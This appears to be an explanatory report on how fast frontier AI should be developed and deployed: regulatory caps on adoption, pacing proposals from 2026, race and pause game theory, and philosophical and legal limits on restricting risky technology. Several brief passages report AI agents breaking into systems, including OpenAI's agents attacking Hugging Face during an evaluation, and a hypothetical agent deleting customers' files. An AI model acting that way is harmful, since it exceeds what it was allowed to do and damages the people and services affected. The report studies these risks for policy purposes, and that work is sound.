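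To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would proceed if it ran the company, using only the information the regulator has. Suppose it would offer an AI agent to 100,000 people in the first quarter and, if nothing went badly wrong, to a million in the second. Those numbers become the cap. If the agent starts deleting customers' files when it has 60,000 users, the regulator can stop the expansion there. If outside researchers find a fault during the quarter, the regulator can refuse the next increase. The cap never falls, because in the model nobody can reverse the spread of the technology.

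Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule in a very broad class gives society a better worst-case result than the cap. The worst case covers everything the company might privately know and a wide range of motives, as long as the company is more willing to gamble than society is. If the company knows nothing extra, no rule can beat the regulator's own plan, and the cap stops the company from adopting faster than that plan. If it knows more, it might choose to go slower. Any risk that makes it hold back is one that society, being less willing to gamble, would also want to avoid. A tax sets no such limit, because a company that expects enormous profits may pay it and go faster.

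They also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because companies have less reason to comply now if they expect the regulator to give in later.

The guarantee depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger, so a regulator with a badly wrong estimate will set the cap in the wrong place. It also covers only the worst case, and a well-designed tax could do better on average. The proof does not apply to a company that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

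They also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models was premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under a speed limit, several years without significant harm would raise the cap, and an attack could freeze it.

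### Can faster progress be safer?

All these models treat the old technology as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that the world already contains dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so standing still is dangerous too. They distinguish state risk, which builds up the longer the world stays at a level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from advancing to the next level. For example, a stockpile of warheads creates state risk every year it exists, while an experiment with a new virus creates transition risk when scientists carry it out.

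If all danger is state risk, faster progress lowers the total risk. Suppose humanity must pass through two dangerous levels of technology before it reaches a safe one. The hazard rate, or yearly chance of catastrophe, is 0.1% at the first level and 0.5% at the second. If each level lasts 50 years, the hazard adds up to 0.30, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 1 − e^(−0.30), or 26%. If progress is twice as fast, each level lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 14%. If progress stops at the first level, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually.

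Faster progress still raises the danger in the short run, because the riskier second level begins after 25 years instead of 50. Someone who cares only about the next few decades could reasonably want to slow down, while someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival would want to speed up. This reverses the usual positions in the debate. The case for speeding up depends on people being able to reach a safe level. If the hazard never falls enough, a temporary burst of progress makes no difference to the final outcome.

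Wealth can also make people safer, because richer people will give up more consumption for protection. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about pollution. In that case, faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

Both effects depend on policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve at a fixed pace, regardless of technological progress. Danger can then grow faster than the safeguards, and faster progress can reduce a fair chance of survival to zero. Their argument is therefore a poor reason to oppose safety rules as such, since the second effect occurs only if richer societies adopt them.

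The case for speed weakens when each advance carries its own risk. If training a certain model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance is the same in 2027 as in 2029, and the only way to avoid it is never to train the model. But faster progress raises the total risk if companies make more mistakes when they rush, or if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another.

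The table uses invented numbers: at today's pace, state risk adds up to 2% and transition risk to 8%. In the last column, doubling the pace also doubles the danger of each advance. (Adding percentages slightly overstates the combined chance of catastrophe.)

| Pace of progress | State risk | Total if speed doesn't affect the danger of an advance | Total if rushing makes advances more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
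| Half of today's | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Today's | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Twice today's | 1% | 9% | 17% |

When rushing is dangerous, the safest pace in this example is half of today's. Going even slower would add more state risk than it removed in transition risk. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest pace is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This rules out a permanent halt as the safest choice, but it doesn't show that today's pace is too slow. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper by the business newsletter 2PM, goes further and claims that slowing down usually raises the chance of civilisational failure, which would be false in the last column of the table.

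The argument is harder to apply to AI alone, too, because the 2024 version of the paper, also by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, considered faster progress in all technologies at once. Faster AI progress lowers the risk from nuclear war only if AI helps prevent a war or limit the damage. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk. It puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, which is also far too low to justify hurrying. The 1% is the weak point, since nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI.

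AI also creates state risk, because a model already in use can cause harm for as long as people run it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that slowing AI development prolongs this risk and does not by itself make each advance safer. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) A slowdown helps only if researchers use the extra time to make models safer, and Gan notes that nobody knows how productive that research is.

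### Which facts would settle it

A regulator can't choose between these models on theory alone, but some of the facts that separate them are observable.

| Question | Answer that favours going slower | Answer that favours going faster | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reveals the harm? | Tests and small pilots | Only widespread use | How many serious faults found after release had earlier tests missed? |
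| Can people stop using the AI? | No | Yes | When companies withdrew earlier models, how many users kept a copy or couldn't work without one? |
| Where does the danger come from? | Rushed advances to stronger models | Time spent with today's technology | Do incidents cluster around new models, or continue at the same rate with old ones? |
| Does extra time make AI safer? | Yes | No | How far do failure rates fall when researchers keep working on the same model? |

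The answer depends on the kind of AI, so adopting every kind at the same speed would probably be a mistake. A company can switch off an AI tutor that runs on the company's own servers, and problems with exam results would show up in a pilot. That favours early but limited use, provided schools keep the ability to teach without the tutor. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies, so there is more reason to test the model before release.

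The frontier AI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face suggests that people can learn about some dangers before release. This supports Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, although the test itself caused the damage.

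## What would slowing frontier AI cost if rivals keep going?

In most of the models so far, a single decision-maker controls the pace. A real government can slow its own companies but not another country's. If it does, it may lose its technological lead as well as output, and a less careful rival might build the dangerous system anyway. In 2026, several groups proposed slowing frontier AI, and this was the main objection to their proposals.

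### The pacing proposals of 2026

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request is for the means to slow down and does not include a length of delay.

A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the US government could impose without waiting for other countries. The group, which forecasts AI progress, calls them tentative.

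| Option | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Compute floors | Use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak, when it is worth least |
| Older models for research | Use only models at least nine months old to help develop new ones | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
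| Risk ceiling | Keep each company's existential risk below, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors | The estimates are subjective, and companies will press assessors to lower them |

The AI Futures Project thinks the risk ceiling would be best if governments could run it competently. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone. An agreement with China might gain years or even decades. The group wants aggressive slowing to begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin now.

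Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his steps: outside evaluators at every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

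In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An agency could extend the waiting period, and safety work would be exempt. The proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's third option, but with a wait about a third as long. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). If Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead.

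He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control.

The US administration rejected the September proposal within days. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. China's state-run Global Times also criticized the proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered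 the Hardest Test*.

The administration's argument depends on the claims that slowing down would mean losing the lead and that the lead is worth more than any safety the delay could provide.

### Would the United States lose its lead?

The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this estimate as its starting point. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

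China's dependence on American progress matters more for a slowdown than the size of the American lead. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and they can later buy the same training data at a lower price. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead. Distillation closes about half of that lead. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they slow down too.

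How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how much it cuts the compute used to develop stronger models. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds about 3.3 months. Halving the compute that American companies spend on stronger models would then shorten their lead by roughly three months in the long run. The 70% and 25% floors would leave only 5% of compute for that research. A company that now spends half its compute on it would have to cut that amount by 90%, which would shorten the lead by nearly 11 months. ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would take away "a chunk" of the lead but not all of it therefore looks reasonable for moderate or short restrictions, but doubtful for severe ones that last.

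Delaying releases would probably reduce America's lead less than slowing development would, because American companies could keep developing new models while Chinese companies waited longer for something to copy. This assumes that Chinese companies can keep copying models through distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. If the safeguards hold, Chinese companies will depend less on American releases, so delaying those releases will slow them less.

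In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the wider belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that giving up the rules won't bring the promised lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security.

For his first claim, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures come from a report published in 2025, and a gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lead in time, because two models that both score close to the maximum can be two points apart even if one is many months ahead. If leads do last only months, deregulation gains little, as he infers, but a slowdown can also lose the lead within months. His second claim, that good rules often speed up innovation, is hard to reconcile with the losses economists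 found after the GDPR, although privacy law may be a poor guide to safety rules.

His third argument is the strongest, because a lead does little to make the leader safer if it can't control its models or keep others from stealing them. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to superhuman AI without better security, China may have it soon afterwards. Slowing down while they improve security could leave them with a larger lead when it matters most.

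### A promise about danger and a promise about delay

Suppose a government decides that it can accept a delay of about a year. It could promise people who fear AI that it will limit the monthly risk of catastrophe, and promise people who fear China that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late. In a November 2026 working paper, Li Gan asks when a government can keep both promises.

The answer depends on how productive safety research is, meaning how much a month of research reduces the danger of all later models. If research is productive, a short delay brings the danger below the ceiling. Otherwise, companies must either wait beyond the deadline or exceed the ceiling. The government has to make its promises before anyone knows how productive the research is.

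Gan takes his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI would go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humanity irreversibly loses control of it. In his model,

hazard rate = (hazard rate without safety knowledge) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of every later model.

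Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard rate at 4.9% a month for three leading companies combined. Without safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.) Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard rate almost six times. If companies put all their compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, and the whole task would take 17.2 months. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is less than 57% of the central estimate (17.2 divided by 30), the work will take longer than that, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay.

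Meeting that minimum isn't enough, since companies also need compute to build the stronger models. Gan proposes that companies first stop improving capabilities for up to a year and use all their compute for safety research. Compute doubles every six months in his scenario, so after a year they have four times as much. They can then repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety or customers.

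| Productivity that a government can count on | Can it keep both promises? | Safety work before development resumes | Customer services lost over five years | Remaining risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 57% of the central estimate | No | – | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 12 months | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |

The plan that cuts the risk from 75% to 8% gives up 13% of AI services on average over five years. Because services grow enormously in that time, the average understates the early loss: customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. Even under the plan with the smaller overall loss, they go without about half of their services over the first two years. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing regardless, although a company with no customers for two and a half years would have no sales revenue to pay for it.

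These percentages are all estimates, not measurements. Gan's central estimate is that a month of research with the usual share of compute removes 8.3% of later danger. He bases it on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a risk ceiling could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Others think the initial risk is much lower. Gan mentions a forecast of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower initial risk doesn't change the productivity thresholds in the table, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, but there is less to gain from the same loss of services.

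If safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, either the delay or the risk will be greater than planned. Slowing development enough to stay under the risk ceiling would delay AI by 25 months if productivity were half the central estimate, and by 52 months if it were a quarter. Compute floors would fix the delay at a year but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, the floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. A government mainly worried about China might still prefer the floors, since it would know in advance how long the delay would be.

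Extra safety research doesn't have to slow progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers taking the compute from customers rather than from capability research, so that every new capability arrives on time. Giving up 11.5% of customer services during the 18 months would lower a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. This is the obvious place to start for someone who accepts these inputs and refuses to give up any lead, although it leaves far more risk than the year of learning.

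### What a race does to the incentives

Companies and countries may race even when they would all be safer going slowly. In the best-known model of this, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two developers each choose either to be careful, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or to rush, with a 25% risk. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The table shows results for different values that a developer might place on a safe win by its rival.

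| Value of a rival's safe win | Both are careful | One rushes while its rival is careful (value to the one that rushes) | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first row, each developer prefers to be careful if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to rush, being careful is worth only 0.60, so it rushes too. In the second row, each rushes whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. Anyone who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" values a rival's win at close to zero, which makes a pact almost impossible to keep without enforcement.

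Armstrong and his co-authors found that danger can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. They also found that danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. This is a drawback of publishing detailed measurements of each company's progress. Gan describes a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which either competing firms or a single planner divides resources between speed and safety.

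The New Indian Express describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, which is closer to what critics fear, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but restricting its chips doesn't have the same effect. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might then do more to bring about a joint pause than export controls would, although controls could still give the leader more time.

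A foreign rival that keeps racing also changes which domestic rule is safest. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when models are most dangerous and can do the most useful safety research. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that with such a rival, a monthly risk ceiling and a rule requiring older models for research both lower the leader's own risk and raise the world's. Both rules slow the leader late, when a rival that catches up would also have very capable AI. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project's preferred option could therefore do harm if the United States adopted it alone, at least under Gan's assumptions about the rival.

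### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone gives its competitors a chance to get ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own efforts to stay at the frontier encourage others to race.

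If competitors agree to slow down, they may break competition law, because an agreement to hold back better products resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output. A safety motive is a weak defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that low bids would endanger the public. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver and acknowledges that some kinds of coordination "will require government support".

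Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed an earlier scheme in which developers respond together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Such a pact would probably be easier to defend than a general limit on progress, since it would restrict competition only after evidence of danger appeared.

A waiver would also have an economic cost. Companies that had agreed not to overtake one another could charge more for the models they already sell. They might use the same meetings to write standards that keep newcomers out, as Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, expects to happen with rules aimed at frontier companies. A law that imposed the same waiting period on all of them wouldn't need a waiver, because the companies wouldn't be making an agreement.

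### Why a pause between countries gets harder to keep

An agreement with China would remove the main objection to a slowdown, but only while each country could respond in time if the other cheated. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's technology. If the leader stops, this help fades as the follower gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months, which is also roughly how long the leader has to discover and respond to a secret breach.

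That time shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement would need only 5.7 months to catch up. With less time to react, each country has to monitor the other more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. The table shows how many months a voluntary pause can last, according to Gan.

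| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries have reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Basic pause | 18.9 months |
| Pause with verified safety research by both countries | 25.5 months |
| Basic pause with monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Basic pause with monitoring at twice the cost | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is almost twice the longest period in the table. Gan chose the costs and national gains for illustration, so his dates are not a forecast. The mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers, but it does require compute to keep growing. If the two countries also agreed to stop adding chips, the time to respond would shrink much more slowly or not at all.

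The cost of monitoring is the hardest of these numbers to guess. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, according to The New Indian Express. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. If telling them apart required each government to give the other constant access to its most secret computers, both might end up in the last row of the table.

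## When may a state restrict freedom to prevent an uncertain catastrophe?

A rule that slows AI development or blocks a model's release stops people from doing things that might never hurt anybody. Most political philosophers think a state may stop people from harming others. They disagree much more about whether it may restrict conduct that only might cause harm, which nearly always describes the release of a powerful AI model.

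### Mill on risk and poison

Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), a state may use force against an adult only "to prevent harm to others", never just for his own good. It clearly applies to a company whose AI shuts down a hospital, but less clearly to one whose AI has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so.

Mill accepts that a risk of harm can be enough to justify restricting freedom. He thinks a policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment even if nothing goes wrong, because he creates "a definite risk of damage". But he thinks society should put up with the vague loss it suffers when a man ruins only his own health. Mill doesn't say how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as definite, and he warns that even probable damage doesn't always justify interference.

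Of Mill's examples, poisons are the closest to AI, because they can kill but also have innocent uses. He would ban them if murder were their only use. Since it isn't, he would require a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejects requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because it would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to get. An AI company could keep a similar register by checking its customers' identities and logging their requests, although that raises surveillance problems.

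Mill prefers a register of poison sales to a ban because governments can abuse prevention more easily than punishment. Almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so a state that may restrict whatever makes crime easier may restrict nearly everything. But a register works mainly by helping the police catch a murderer afterwards. It wouldn't deter an attacker who expects to die, and catching the attacker does little good if the first crime kills a million people.

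### Why a state can't ban every risk or allow every risk

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from the stricter view that rights are like property boundaries, which nobody may cross without the owner's consent. Nozick asks how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation, and he finds no principled answer.

A state could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act whose expected harm exceeds a fixed limit. But people who think that stealing a penny violates someone's rights can't set the limit higher than a penny. At $10 million per statistical life, a one in a billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one cent. A limit that low would forbid many ordinary activities, probably including driving.

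Allowing every risk is no better, since it would let a stranger play Russian roulette on you. Nozick points out that trains and mines may endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette played with a gun that has enough chambers. A society that allows trains and mines but bans the game is judging each activity's value as well as its danger.

Barbara Fried (2012) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*. She argues that cost-benefit analysis is "the only game in town" for setting standards for useful but risky acts, because its critics have offered no real alternative. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* similarly argues that even property rights must generally allow small infringements for significant gains, since nobody would accept the consequences of stronger protection.

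Nozick lists three policies towards a risky act. The state can forbid it, allow it if the person compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Compensating only the victims fails for a catastrophe for the same reasons that ex post liability does. Compensating everyone at risk could require enormous payments. At $10 million per statistical life, a company that exposed 340 million Americans to a one-in-a-million risk of death would owe each of them $10, or $3.4 billion in total. For a risk of one in 10,000, it would owe $340 billion. Nozick considers compensating everyone at risk fairer than the alternatives, but thinks the cost of measuring every risk and making every payment may rule it out.

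That leaves prohibition for the worst risks, and Nozick argues that those who impose it must sometimes compensate the people they restrict. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive for their own safety, they should make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis, because almost everyone drives and the ban leaves him worse off than people normally are. But they owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using a dangerous process, because he can earn a living in other ways. By this test, a large AI developer would get no compensation for a blocked release if it had other profitable products. A researcher who could work only with that model might have a claim.

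A state that forbids a risky activity and compensates the people it restricts is still using force against someone who may never harm anybody. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, objects that Nozick implicitly gives up the idea that natural rights are absolute. Giving up that idea is probably unavoidable, because absolute rights against risk would forbid ordinary activities such as running trains, as well as reckless ones such as Russian roulette.

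### Does a licence make people less free?

On one account, freedom is the absence of interference. Mill writes that "all restraint, qua restraint, is an evil", though he thinks many restraints are worth having. A law requiring a licence to train a frontier model would therefore reduce freedom from the day it took effect, even if every applicant got a licence. A company that trained a model without a licence and never harmed anyone would not reduce anyone's freedom.

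In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues instead that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning the power to interfere in their lives without having to consider their interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could. But a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they can control it, for instance through elections and courts.

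An unregulated company that could endanger everyone is in some ways like the kind master, because the public depends on its goodwill even when nothing goes wrong. On Pettit's account, this dependence may be a greater loss of freedom than the licence. Mill made a related point about families when he wrote that the state must keep "a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over others.

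But Pettit describes interference as more or less intentional, or at least as something people are responsible for. That description fits a reckless developer better than one whose model fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. A licensing office can also have arbitrary power, because developers depend on its officials' goodwill if those officials may refuse a licence without giving reasons. His account therefore supports licences with published criteria and a right of appeal, but not a regulator with unlimited discretion.

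Someone who defines freedom as non-interference can still support the licence, because a catastrophe would interfere with people's lives far more than the licence would. But she has to weigh a certain restriction against an uncertain disaster, whereas Pettit can count the company's unchecked power as already a loss of freedom.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act against serious threats before there is proof of harm. Under the mild version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

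The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including regulation. An AI that designs drugs might cause an accident, but if a state banned it, patients who needed those drugs might die. No one could prove that either choice was safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

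The economist James Broughel agrees. In *Rules for Robots* (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2023), he gives the example of golden rice, a crop genetically engineered to treat vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years, and many people in poor countries died as a result.

Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes. If one option could end in catastrophe and nobody can say how likely that is, a government may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. It should still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. This principle supports better security against the theft of AI models, because the worst likely outcome is wasted money. It is less useful for judging a long pause that might let a hostile state take the lead, because both options could then end in catastrophe. The choice again depends on how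 likely and how bad each outcome is.

### Permission by default

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise.

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar position on AI. It argues that existing laws against fraud and discrimination can handle much of the harm, and that the benefits of promising technologies have outweighed their dangers "in every historical case". Asbestos and leaded petrol are counterexamples. History is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because no one would have survived to record a technology that caused it.

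Broughel wants regulators to present more than a few anecdotes as evidence that a problem exists, define the result they want, and compare several solutions, including doing nothing. He places the burden of proof on people who want rules before harm occurs.

Broughel also warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous harm to justify any cost. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by a whole population can justify almost any compliance cost, even when the catastrophe is very unlikely. Broughel would therefore rely less on such calculations and ask for evidence that the danger is real and that the rule would work.

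Disregarding tiny probabilities of catastrophe is a good defence against invented ones. But the median estimates of catastrophe from AI in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, which is not tiny. People who dismiss these estimates as Pascal's mugging must first show that they are far too high, though anyone who relies on them must also explain why a survey of opinions counts as evidence.

Asking for evidence also works only if evidence appears before the catastrophe, and Broughel presumes that there will be early signs. When he wrote, he could say that concrete evidence of existential risk was scarce. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are arguably the kind of early sign he expected, although they don't show that extinction is likely.

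### A ban on publishing a dangerous model

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone without scientific training make a dangerous pathogen. Its developer wants to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or change it. The government is considering a ban on publication, but would let the developer offer the model through its own website. (Whether constitutional law allows such a ban is a separate question.)

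| Position | Who has to make the case? | How likely must the harm be? | Does the consent of those at risk matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | The government | A "definite risk", with no number | Yes, people may choose risks only for themselves |
| Nozick | Not settled, but those who forbid may owe compensation | No principled cut-off | Yes, consent can make a risk permissible |
| Strong precautionary principle | The developer | A plausible threat is enough | Affected people should have a say |
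| Sunstein | Neither side has to prove a probability | Unknown, if the worst case is catastrophic | Not part of the test |
| Thierer | The government | Enough for a "compelling case" | Not part of the test |
| Broughel | The government | "Fairly likely", if the harm is also devastating and irreversible | Not part of the test |

When the evidence is inconclusive, whether the state may impose a restriction depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the model helped novices with some laboratory tasks, but nobody knows whether they could complete a weapon. Under the strong precautionary principle, the developer must keep the weights private until it shows that publication is safe. Under Thierer's presumption, the developer may publish them unless the government justifies a ban. The government can lift a mistaken ban but can't recall published weights, which is a reason to put the burden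 on the developer in this case.

Broughel might support this ban, because his example of a reasonable restriction is a limit on software that is likely to make pathogens easy to produce. But his view would still conflict with cost-benefit analysis if the risk were small. An attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion at $10 million per life. A ban that cost users $1 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one in 1,000. Few people would call an attack with a yearly chance of about one in 1,000 "fairly likely".

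The ban's effect also depends on which other models are available. The Cato Institute commentary expresses doubt that regulation can stop people from using open-source AI they can download. Regulation can't stop them from using models already online, but a ban could still keep a more dangerous one off the internet. The ban would achieve little if a foreign company published an equally capable model.

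Mill's poison register favours access through the developer's website, because no seller could keep a register once the weights were public. Pettit's account is more mixed. Publishing the weights would give strangers a dangerous power over everyone else, but banning publication would leave users dependent on a company that could cut them off at will. A ban would be easier to defend on his account if the law also gave customers a right to challenge being cut off.

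The people an attack might kill have not agreed to the risk. According to Warren, nearly all natural-rights theorists accept that clearheaded and informed consent can permit what would otherwise violate someone's rights, but no developer could get such consent from everyone on Earth. Nozick discusses a substitute from Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Drivers, for example, endanger others and accept the same danger in return, though even this is unfair to children who die before they are old enough to drive.

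The bargain fits frontier models less well, since almost everyone would bear the risk and very few people will ever publish one. A developer could reply that millions of people would benefit from using the model, which is a reasonable answer to people who want to use it, but not to those who would give it up to avoid the risk.

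## Do safety rules restrict speech, research and the use of computers?

An American court reviewing a ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights would probably start by asking whether publishing them is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting freedom of speech, and the main lawsuits against AI rules rely on it. Because it applies only to governments, a user has no First Amendment claim against a company whose chatbot refuses to answer a question, but she might have one against a law that required the chatbot to refuse.

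### Is computer code speech?

In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The licence was therefore a prior restraint, which is a rule that stops speech before it happens and which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, had no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

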